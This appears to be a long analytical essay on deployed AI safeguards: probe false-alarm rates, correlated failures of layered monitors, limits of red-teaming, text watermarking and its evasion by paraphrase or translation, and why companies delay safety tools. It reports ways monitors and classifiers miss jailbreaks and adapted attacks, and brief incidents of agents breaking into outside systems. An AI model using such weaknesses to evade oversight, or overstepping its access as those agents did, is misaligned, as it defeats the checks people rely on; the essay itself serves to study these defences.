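False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because a single task gives the monitor many chances to raise one. If a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag nearly 10% of harmless tasks that take 100 steps. A company that reports the rate per step could therefore greatly understate how often false alarms interrupt people's work.

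A threshold that works well can also stop working when the company updates the model, because the update may shift the activations the probe reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that ordinary updates changed the false positive rate at a fixed threshold while AUROC barely moved. Checking only AUROC would have missed most of the failures, but running the probe on a trusted set of harmless prompts after each update caught most of them. Resetting the threshold on such prompts brought the rate back to its target. The researchers warn against resetting it on live traffic, where the share of harmful requests can change and attackers can influence the data.

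The choice of harmless examples matters in training too. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested a standard probe on clean versions of the attacked material and on harmless text that looked like an attack. The probe wrongly flagged 80% of the clean versions and 98% of the lookalikes. Adding such examples to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%, and the probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. The improvement was smaller in applications that had not appeared in training. False positive rates of 11% and 17% are still far too high for blocking, but the improvement required no new interpretability method.

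### Whether layers add up

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses arithmetic to show why defence in depth is attractive. If two tools each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. A third such tool would reduce this to 0.1%.

Suppose two tools each miss 10% of attacks, and a fifth of each tool's misses have a common cause that defeats both. Both tools then miss 2% of attacks (0.2 × 10%) for that shared reason. Each tool also misses another 8% independently, which adds about 0.6% (0.08 × 0.08) that both miss, for a total of about 2.6%. A third tool with the same weakness lowers the total only to about 2.05%, and adding more such tools can't bring it below 2%. A company in this position should look for a tool without that weakness, even if it is less accurate.

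Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a more general formula. If two tools have miss rates *p₁* and *p₂* on the same inputs, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

*p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*.

If two tools each miss 10% of problems, the share that gets past both is 1% plus 9% times the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.2 therefore raises that share from 1% to 2.8%. A second tool still helps as long as it catches anything the first misses, but it may help far less than a company expects if it assumes the misses are independent.

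Engineers have known for decades that people working separately can still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers independently wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Similarly, in a recent study of code written by twelve AI models, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

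Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested tools that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out, both singly and together. The tools were four language models acting as judges and a set of 174 rules that look for suspicious patterns in the text of an action. The test included 1,119 actions, 560 of which the tools were supposed to block.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these. Both missed 5.2%, nearly half of each judge's misses, compared with about 1.1% if their failures had been independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Using judges from different companies brought little or no clear benefit, so adding a different kind of check seems to matter more than adding a different supplier.

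Yang could not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. He found no link between their failures, but his test was too small to rule one out, and nobody was adapting their attacks to the tools. The rules also did much worse in an unfamiliar area, missing 53% of the bad actions in a set about cloud computing and similar systems. When Yang added rules for that area, the rule set's miss rate fell by a fifth, but it caught no additional bad actions that a group of three judges had missed. A company that tested only the rules would have seen an improvement, even though the combined system had not improved.

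The choice between blocking and reviewing also affects these figures. One judge often referred an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. It missed 1.4% of the bad actions if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it does not. The lower figure is right only if someone reviews the referrals and stops the bad actions.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards, mainly around a small, older open model. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks got past the full stack than measurements of the individual layers had predicted. Those measurements also predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. These results probably don't carry over directly to the much stronger systems that companies use, but they show why a company should test the assembled system, since each layer that can block also adds false refusals.

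Anthropic's results fit Yang's finding about different kinds of check. Scores from its probe and its separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Checking who is asking differs even more from these methods. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes a project on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The project set off no alarm at first, and Anthropic noticed it because the account had suspicious features.

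If two tools both examine everything and either can block, an attack has to get past both. Anthropic and Google DeepMind save money by having the second tool examine only what the probe sends on, so an attack gets through if either tool misses it. If the probe misses 2% of attacks and the second tool misses 5% of the attacks it receives, together they miss 6.9%. If both tools examined everything and their failures were independent, they would miss 0.1%. The cheaper arrangement also reduces false refusals, but other safeguards, such as the model's own refusal training or checks on accounts, have to stop the attacks that the probe misses.

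### What red-teaming cannot establish

Anthropic's figure of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries measures how often paid testers, working under certain rules for a limited reward, found a method that met a particular standard. It is not a miss rate, and a real attacker might have more expertise, time or money. Every discovery also counts equally towards the figure, although one universal jailbreak posted online could be used by thousands of people who could never have found it themselves. For this kind of attack, the time to first discovery is more informative than the rate of discoveries per query.

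Test results for Anthropic's two-stage design depended on who did the testing. Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the programme did find some, though Cunningham and colleagues say that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants' failure to find one therefore did not mean that none existed. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of the final system, but fewer people had attacked it.

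A tool's miss rate against one kind of attack can be a poor guide to its miss rate against another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the best safeguard let 3% of attacks succeed under one method and 19% under another that took about a thirtieth of the effort. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary prompts blocked none of the prompts their search had adapted to it. Attackers can also try more than once. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that prompt injections were succeeding less often, but that an attacker allowed ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

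Red-teaming is better at revealing faults that nobody thought to look for. During tests of the 2025 prototype, one report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged its answer. The classifier had worked, so testing it alone would have found nothing wrong. Red-teaming results apply only to the version attacked, so a company has to test again when it changes the model, the classifier or the software connecting them. Tests of a model's own conduct are even harder to interpret, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

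## What waiting gains and costs: tools for identifying AI-written text

OpenAI released a tool for identifying AI-written text, then withdrew it. It held back a later tool, which identifies text written by ChatGPT, for years while it researched alternatives. Google deployed a similar tool in 2024 despite similar weaknesses, so comparing the two companies gives some idea of what waiting achieves.

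### A classifier that OpenAI withdrew

In January 2023, when schools feared that students would hand in ChatGPT's work as their own, OpenAI released a classifier to help teachers recognise it. The company had trained a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI. It set a high threshold to keep false positives low, according to the description reproduced in The FPS Review's *OpenAI Shelves AI Classifier for “Low Rate of Accuracy”*.

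The results were still poor. OpenAI reported on its user forum, in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text!*, that the classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written texts in a "challenge set" of English texts as likely AI-written, along with 9% of the human-written ones. If the same rates held for 1,000 essays, 200 of them AI-written, the classifier would catch 52 of the AI-written essays and wrongly flag 72 of the human-written ones.

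OpenAI called its classifier "not fully reliable" and warned that it did especially badly on texts under 1,000 characters. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said it would sometimes be wrong and that nobody should rely on it alone, according to Fortune (2023). Many universities adopted such detectors anyway. Turnitin, which sells one, announced that customers had used it to check 65 million essays in three months, Times Higher Education reported. The figure reflects demand for detectors in general, not how many teachers relied on OpenAI's.

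OpenAI withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy" in a notice added to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The company said it was researching more effective techniques. But OpenAI had known the accuracy on the day of release. It could have learned as much about the tool's errors by giving it to a few researchers, without giving teachers a tool that might lead them to accuse more honest students than dishonest ones.

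### A watermark that OpenAI withheld

A classifier has to infer a text's origin from its style. A watermark is a pattern the developer builds into the text as the model writes it. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines which word the model uses. With a watermark, the system computes that number from a secret key and the previous few words. Readers don't notice a difference, but someone with the key can repeat the computation and check whether the text matches the words it selects more often than chance would explain.

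On August 4, 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT but not released it. The company had debated the project internally for roughly two years, and the tool had been ready for about a year, according to the extract in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. One person told the newspaper that release was "just a matter of pressing a button". APH Networks' *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* reports that the tool was 99.9% effective, according to internal documents. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the texts and the false positive rate.

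In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one, according to a passage that Willison (2024) quoted. In another survey, almost 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI added a watermark, according to Search Engine Journal.

OpenAI responded by updating an older blog post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), which confirmed the watermark's existence, as The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) noted. OpenAI called the method highly accurate, even after limited paraphrasing, but said it was trivial to get around by translating the text or having another model reword it. The company also worried about stigmatising non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid, but did not mention losing users. Even a low false positive rate would produce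 many false positives across a large volume of text, so OpenAI was also researching signed metadata, which would produce none. It gave priority to marking images and audio, where it thought the risks were higher.

### SynthID in Gemini

Google had by then begun watermarking text from its Gemini chatbots with a system called SynthID. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. In a simplified version, the model uses its usual probabilities to draw two candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word). A function of a secret key and the four preceding tokens gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The model chooses the candidate with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie.

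Suppose two words are equally likely at every step. Half the time both draws produce the same word, so the key makes no difference. When they differ, the winner scores 1 three times in four. Overall, 62.5% of the words score 1, compared with 50% in text written without the key. In 200 words we would expect 125 ones instead of 100, which would happen by chance less than once in 3,000 texts. In 20 words we would expect 12 or 13 instead of 10, which could easily happen by chance. The real system gets more evidence from each word by running about 30 rounds with different scores, but it also works better on longer texts.

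By the same arithmetic, text on some subjects is harder to watermark. If only one word is right, as in the answer to a sum, both draws almost always produce it, so the key rarely affects the result. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next words, and that training on human feedback can concentrate it further. Watermarking may therefore become harder while a company waits.

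Google DeepMind tested SynthID on live traffic, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. It found no significant difference. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. These tests were good evidence that the watermark would not make Gemini's responses worse, but they did not measure how often the detector would recognise an essay after a student had edited it. In separate evaluations, SynthID's watermark was easier to detect than those produced by the best existing methods.

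Google released SynthID knowing it was incomplete. Google DeepMind (2024) said the tool "isn't a silver bullet" but called it an important building block for more reliable tools, and planned to publish the code so that other developers could use it. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research there, told Axios (*Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024) that a very sophisticated method is useless if nobody can run it at the scale of real AI products.

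### What European law changed

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can read. Providers of systems already on the market before that date had until December 2 to comply under the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on July 27, according to Cooley. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

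A voluntary Code of Practice, published in June, sets out one way to comply. Its signatories must watermark text of 200 tokens or more (about 150 English words) and generally offer a free way to check for the watermark. They must also make their detection systems compatible with other signatories' systems by February 2, 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Under the Code, watermarks should survive paraphrasing and deliberate attempts to remove them. No current text watermark does this reliably, but the requirements apply only "as far as technically feasible", according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page.

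About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google already watermarked most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age. Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID for new Claude models and applies it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe. In August, Anthropic was still working on adding it to older models and promised to offer a detector soon.

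OpenAI announced its plans on October 5. It built its own watermark, textGrain, which it uses by default only for people in the EU. Business customers anywhere can switch it on for text they generate through OpenAI's API. Only approved researchers and institutions can use the detector. OpenAI considers this consistent with its obligations, although the Code calls for a detector open to ordinary users too. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

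### Which reasons for waiting held up

OpenAI was right that rewording weakens a watermark, but waiting did not solve the problem. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the textGrain watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, but did much worse on mathematics. When OpenAI replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, detection fell from 92% to 66%. Replacing a quarter reduced it to 17%, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch*.

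SynthID's design helps explain such a steep drop. Each token's score depends on that token and the four before it, so changing one token can spoil five scores. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only 24% of positions keep both their original token and the original four before it (0.75⁵). OpenAI's system also uses the preceding text, so edits probably weaken it in a similar way.

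textGrain may be harder to detect than older watermarks in long texts where only a small share of the tokens still carry the watermark. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) let that share shrink as *n*^(−*p*) and the model's uncertainty about each token shrink as *n*^(−*q*), where *n* is the length of the text. They proved that textGrain, in its basic form, is detectable only if *p* + *q* < 1/2. For Gumbel-max, a method from 2022, the condition is 2*p* + *q* < 1, which is easier to meet whenever *q* is above zero.

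In a text of 10,000 tokens where the most likely token has a 90% chance at each step, so that *q* is 1/4, textGrain would need roughly 1,000 surviving tokens and Gumbel-max about 320, ignoring constants. In exchange, textGrain lets the model give more varied answers to the same prompt, which was one of OpenAI's aims. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the weakness to one feature of textGrain's construction and show that a watermark can preserve variety without that feature. They also designed a better detector. Their paper appeared in the same month as OpenAI's announcement, which suggests that outsiders can help quickly once a company publishes its method.

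OpenAI says textGrain was at least as detectable as SynthID in the company's own tests, so the years of work were not wasted. But they led more to a different tradeoff between variety and detectability than to a stronger tool. Signed metadata, the alternative OpenAI hoped for in 2024, has not solved the problem either, because plain text cannot carry it.

The concern about non-native writers has also lasted. A watermark can stigmatise them even when the detector is right, which is a separate problem from classifiers that may wrongly flag them more often. Anthropic says that a light proofread may leave too few of Claude's words to detect, but that a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. Someone who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it will therefore hand in a watermarked text, although the ideas and argument are their own. Axios' *Anthropic's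 text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same problem for press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts. Detection also varies by language. At a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI reports detection rates from 42.2% for Romanian to 69.0% for Spanish, though it can strengthen the watermark where detection is weak.

The worry about false positives was a good reason to restrict the detector, but not to leave the text unmarked, because a watermark can't lead to an accusation until someone runs a detector. OpenAI could have marked ChatGPT's text from 2023 and let only researchers check it, much as it now does in Europe. That would have given it three years of evidence about how people edit AI-written text. Nobody can add this kind of watermark later without changing the wording, so text that ChatGPT wrote without one will remain unmarked.

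The harm from waiting is hard to estimate, because students who wanted to cheat could have moved to a chatbot without a watermark, and schools might have trusted the detector too much. The risk of losing users to such a chatbot, a commercial obstacle to adopting safety tools in general, fell when the law also applied to competitors. OpenAI's timing suggests that the law mattered more than any technical advance, since the company says it introduced text watermarks to comply and still does not use them by default elsewhere.

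### Essays and weapons

A detector of AI-written essays and a classifier that guards against weapons can both raise false alarms and miss real cases, but the harm from these errors differs greatly between the two. If a teacher thinks a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed case of cheating, they should act only when the chance that an AI wrote the essay is above 10/11, or about 91%. In the example of 1,000 essays, 42% of the 2023 classifier's flags would be right. With textGrain's rates for short, unedited passages, 95% would be right if all 200 AI-written essays carried the watermark. If every student who used AI replaced a quarter of the words, that would fall to 81%, too low for the teacher to act on.

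With a weapons classifier, unlike a detector of AI-written text, a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and answering it is 100,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The company should then refuse any request whose chance of being dangerous is above roughly one in 100,000. If the classifier had the error rates of OpenAI's 2023 tool, a request it flagged would be nearly three times as likely to be dangerous as the average request. It would therefore be worth using if nothing better existed, even though it would refuse 9% of harmless requests. OpenAI had good reasons to withdraw a detector that could harm students, but they don't justify leaving a weapons classifier switched off while the model is on sale.

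Watermarks and weapons safeguards also face different opponents. Brookings argues that watermarking can realistically make evasion harder, so that people can identify most text from popular models, but that it will be of limited use in high-stakes settings. A school gains something from a tool that catches students who don't try to hide their use of AI. A weapons safeguard has to stop people who will keep trying to get around it, so Google's successful release of an easily evaded watermark is not evidence that a model with an easily evaded weapons classifier would be safe to release.

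## What stops companies from adopting tools they already have

OpenAI could have turned on its watermark in 2024 but chose not to. Most safety tools are harder to adopt, because turning a method that works in research into a running safeguard requires work from several groups inside the company.

### From a research result to a running safeguard

A research team that has trained a probe to recognise requests for help with hacking first has to show that it works on real traffic, where promising methods often fail. Google DeepMind, for example, had to redesign its probes to handle very long prompts before Google could use them in Gemini. Ordinary technology companies have a similar problem. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. More than 100 of the studies found that tools and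 guidelines for responsible AI, which covers fairness and privacy as well as safety, were too abstract to apply to real development work.

A product or infrastructure team then has to take over the probe. Its engineers must connect it to the software that serves the model, recheck its threshold whenever the model changes, and deal with users whose work it interrupts. They will get complaints about false alarms but no credit for the attacks it prevents, so they have little reason to volunteer. This obstacle is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The closest evidence in the review is that some companies had not made clear who was responsible for documenting their responsible-AI work.

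Computing costs can also discourage companies from adopting a tool. A probe adds almost nothing, but a monitor that reads long sessions can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The company could otherwise use those chips to serve customers or train its next model.

Finally, an executive can refuse the tool or release the model before the tool is ready, usually to meet a launch date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that companies may press their safety teams to check less or approve a model early. In many of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, leaders resisted responsible-AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

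### What staff say about these obstacles

More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Staff described small teams, insecure jobs and only enough time for superficial checks. The problem was worse at startups. About as many studies found that the people doing the work lacked training. For instance, some data scientists trusted charts they did not understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. Engineers could make the same mistake with a probe if they did not know how to set its threshold.

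Conditions have improved since the studies from before 2023, in which individual enthusiasts often did AI ethics work without any formal process. Later studies describe dedicated jobs, internal rules and regular testing. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

The review is good evidence about ordinary technology firms but weak evidence about the companies that build the most advanced models. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI that make predictions, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants. The interviews show what staff believe is holding them back, but not how often managers rejected a tool that worked.

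Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) looked more closely at generative AI in *Organization Matters*, interviewing 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, including company staff, outside contractors and university researchers. Eleven said red-teaming began only after the software was built, when fixing a serious fault would be expensive. One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss was hinting that the testers should let the defending team win. Another group found it could get into a weather-prediction system and pause its sensors. Managers at first thought the group's fake disaster reports might make good publicity, but later ordered the group to stop the attacks.

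An engineer at an online shopping company said his firm aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst offender and the safest company would give customers a worse product. One engineer's remark can't show how common this attitude is, but it describes a clear reason to leave a working safeguard off or set it loosely, and few people would admit to that in public.

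Evidence from the leading laboratories is thinner. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that found significant concern among their workers. AIWI (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns to protect AI employees who raise concerns, concluded from 16 anonymous cases that companies were cutting back their safety teams. People with complaints are more likely to contact such a group, so its cases cannot show how common the problem is. AIWI has also set up an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and plans to publish a report. The questions cover how companies handle concerns and what keeps employees from speaking up, so the survey may provide more evidence on candour than on which tools companies failed to adopt.

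### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but disbanded the team less than a year later.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company's Superalignment team never received anything close to that amount, citing about six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but the company's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

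The promise was also hard to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% a year for three years and 17% in the last. Under the third reading, a team with 1–2% in its first year was on schedule, and nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

Kahn's sources agree that leaders refused the requests, and one said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. They disagree about the reason. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. OpenAI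 did not answer Kahn's questions.

The Superalignment team was working on a fuller solution, so what happened to it does not show that OpenAI refused to fund a finished tool. By 2026 the company was willing to spend heavily on monitoring its own models. Safety staff may find it easier to get computing power for a safeguard that a model needs before release than for research that no product depends on. If so, companies will tend to fund interim tools over the research meant to replace them.

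### Biologists and Claude Fable 5

Customers dislike safeguards that refuse ordinary requests, and Anthropic expected complaints when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the decision. In the company's tests, the model outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could have given significant help to someone developing a weapon. A classifier that blocks nearly everything about biology is quicker to build than one that can distinguish vaccine projects from weapons projects. Waiting for the narrower classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many customers who never ask about biology.

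On August 7, 2026, Anthropic narrowed the block. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe the allowed harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. These changes cut biology blocks by about 85%. People could now get Fable 5's help with lab results or symptoms. Requests with both good and dangerous uses still went to a weaker model, so professional researchers could not yet use Fable 5 for drug development.

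Loosening a safeguard does not always weaken it. Anthropic could reduce false alarms without more misses by retraining the classifier instead of just raising its threshold. Anthropic checked that the new version would "generally" still catch harmful requests and research with both good and dangerous uses. But its announcement does not include a miss rate for either version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change reduced protection.

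Anthropic had intended to refine the classifier from the start and did not say that complaints made it loosen the block, though they plausibly made the refinement more urgent. Later in the year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduced, that the company's biology safeguards had been "very painful" commercially. Biologists joked about how restrictive the safeguards were, and competitors sometimes advertised their own models as more permissive. Amodei thought keeping misses rare was worth the commercial harm.

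Anthropic had already tried to avoid this kind of friction by hiding another set of safeguards on Fable 5 from users, and had to apologise. Willison (2026) quoted the company's explanation that visible safeguards take time to build because they have to withstand people probing them. The company said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives. In June Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said users would now see each time a safeguard sent their request to a weaker model.

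Customers influenced the design of Anthropic's safeguards but did not stop the company from using them. OpenAI also had reason to worry about losing users over its watermark, and it did not turn the watermark on. A company may accept more lost business to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent cheating on essays. However, OpenAI never gave lost users as its reason, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that they influenced the decision.

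### What companies say about rivals and what they do

Some AI companies have stated in their safety frameworks that competition may affect which safeguards they use. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, quotes such clauses from three frameworks. OpenAI allowed itself to weaken its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm the release and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote that its use of its own safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic reserved a right like OpenAI's in a policy it has since replaced. xAI's framework had no such clause.

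These clauses show that the companies expected competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but not that it has ever made them switch one off. The clearest documented effect of competition is on promises to stop development, as when Anthropic cited other developers' behaviour in dropping its commitment to pause alone. In July 2026 a safety index found companies retreating from their pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index gave companies credit for monitoring chains of thought and for interpretability research, but rated both inadequate to control a sufficiently capable system. Its panel included several researchers and campaigners who are very worried about advanced AI, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey.

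A company can adopt more partial safety tools while weakening its promise to pause. Competition may encourage both, because a classifier lets the company keep selling its model and a pause gives rivals time to catch up.

Anthropic also says it sometimes gave up a lead to finish a safeguard. Amodei wrote that the company had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against hacking. He estimated that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. Amodei was defending his company, and Mowshowitz thought other legitimate considerations had compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several of the cases Amodei listed. Still, the delay is public, and it is hard to explain if competitive pressure always outweighs safety.

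Amodei argues more broadly that a frontier company can raise standards for the whole industry by showing that safeguards are practical. Some companies did build biology classifiers after Anthropic had. But the argument also gives a company a reason to keep up with its rivals, and therefore to reject any safeguard that would slow it down too much.

### Departures and reorganisations

Someone senior enough also has to argue for a safety tool. According to Kahn's sources, when Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, the Superalignment team lost the only member with enough influence to get it more computing power. Leike resigned the same week, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. At least six other safety researchers had left the company in the months before. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in its leaders.

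AIWI reports that OpenAI disbanded two dedicated safety teams in under two years, and that xAI's safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. A group that small could hardly build a classifier, measure its errors and keep it working through every update. xAI's staffing is therefore a more direct obstacle to adoption than a resignation at a company with many safety researchers.

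Reorganisation can also help, because a researcher who moves from a separate safety team to a product team may be better placed to get a tool into use. After Leike's resignation, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasise testing models in development over theories about making future ones safe. Two years later OpenAI was monitoring its models in most settings. Disbanding the Superalignment team did not prevent this, though the company may have lost years of work on a fuller solution.

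People who resign usually complain about the pace of development rather than a particular tool. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and that two current employees publicly agreed with him. A company could plausibly shelve a finished tool because the employee responsible for it had left, but none of these accounts identifies a case.

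### Incidents and disclosure laws

Incidents have been among the strongest pressures on companies to adopt safety tools. OpenAI said it extended its monitoring because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei justified Anthropic's strict biology classifiers partly by attempts to misuse Claude for biological weapons and partly by worrying results from the company's own trials. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose work could support such weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). A misuse attempt that a company catches and publicises can help its safety staff defend an unpopular safeguard. But incidents are an unreliable substitute for planning, because the company learns which tool it needed only after something has gone wrong.

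Laws can pressure companies to adopt tools earlier. The clearest example is OpenAI, which turned on its text watermark in Europe to comply with the AI Act. Deng and colleagues found that staff often cite regulation when they ask their leaders for money, and that companies start writing rules and hiring people even when they only expect a law.

Disclosure laws are less direct, because they require a company to describe its safeguards but may let it choose weak ones. California also requires a company to follow its published safety framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, and kept the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Calvin criticised Anthropic for a similar compliance document, which he said contained no binding rules on using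 models inside the company. Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

Keeping separate documents lets a company comply with a disclosure law without turning its more ambitious practices into legal duties, though it does not prove that either company weakened a safeguard. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and writes reports that satisfy a regulator but change little. Legal scholars have seen American companies respond this way to laws on discrimination and privacy. Deng and colleagues would prefer rules that require companies to show how they acted on the risks they found.

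Insurers could encourage companies to adopt safety tools by charging less to those with better safeguards, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. To set a price, they would need to know how much a classifier or monitor reduces losses. AI has too little history of serious accidents to estimate this well, so insurers' influence on adoption is still more a possibility than a documented effect.

### Liability for safety claims

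The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has authority over unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers, began examining AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It also sought some of their marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The day before, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. When the inquiry became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

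A company that fears liability for false safety claims can improve its safeguards until the claims are true, or it can claim less. Suppose one company states that its classifier stops 95% of dangerous requests, and a regulator finds that it stops 80%. Another company with a worse classifier says only that it takes safety seriously. Only the first has made a claim that a regulator can disprove. If regulators punish only false claims, they will encourage companies to make vague ones, and outsiders will lose the error rates they need to judge a partial tool.

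Liability for unfair practices could correct some of this, because a regulator can object to a harmful product even if the company said nothing about its safety. This liability would be most useful for encouraging tools that protect consumers, such as a chatbot's safeguards for children. A monitor on a company's own coding agents is less closely related to consumer protection, although an agent that escapes the company's systems can harm people who are not the company's customers.

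There is little sign so far that the inquiry has stopped companies from disclosing problems. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several government websites. Anthropic reported its own incidents in October, after the inquiry was public. But government agencies might have discovered these incidents anyway, so the companies had less to lose by reporting them. A better test would be whether they continue to publish miss rates and internal failures that nobody else could find.

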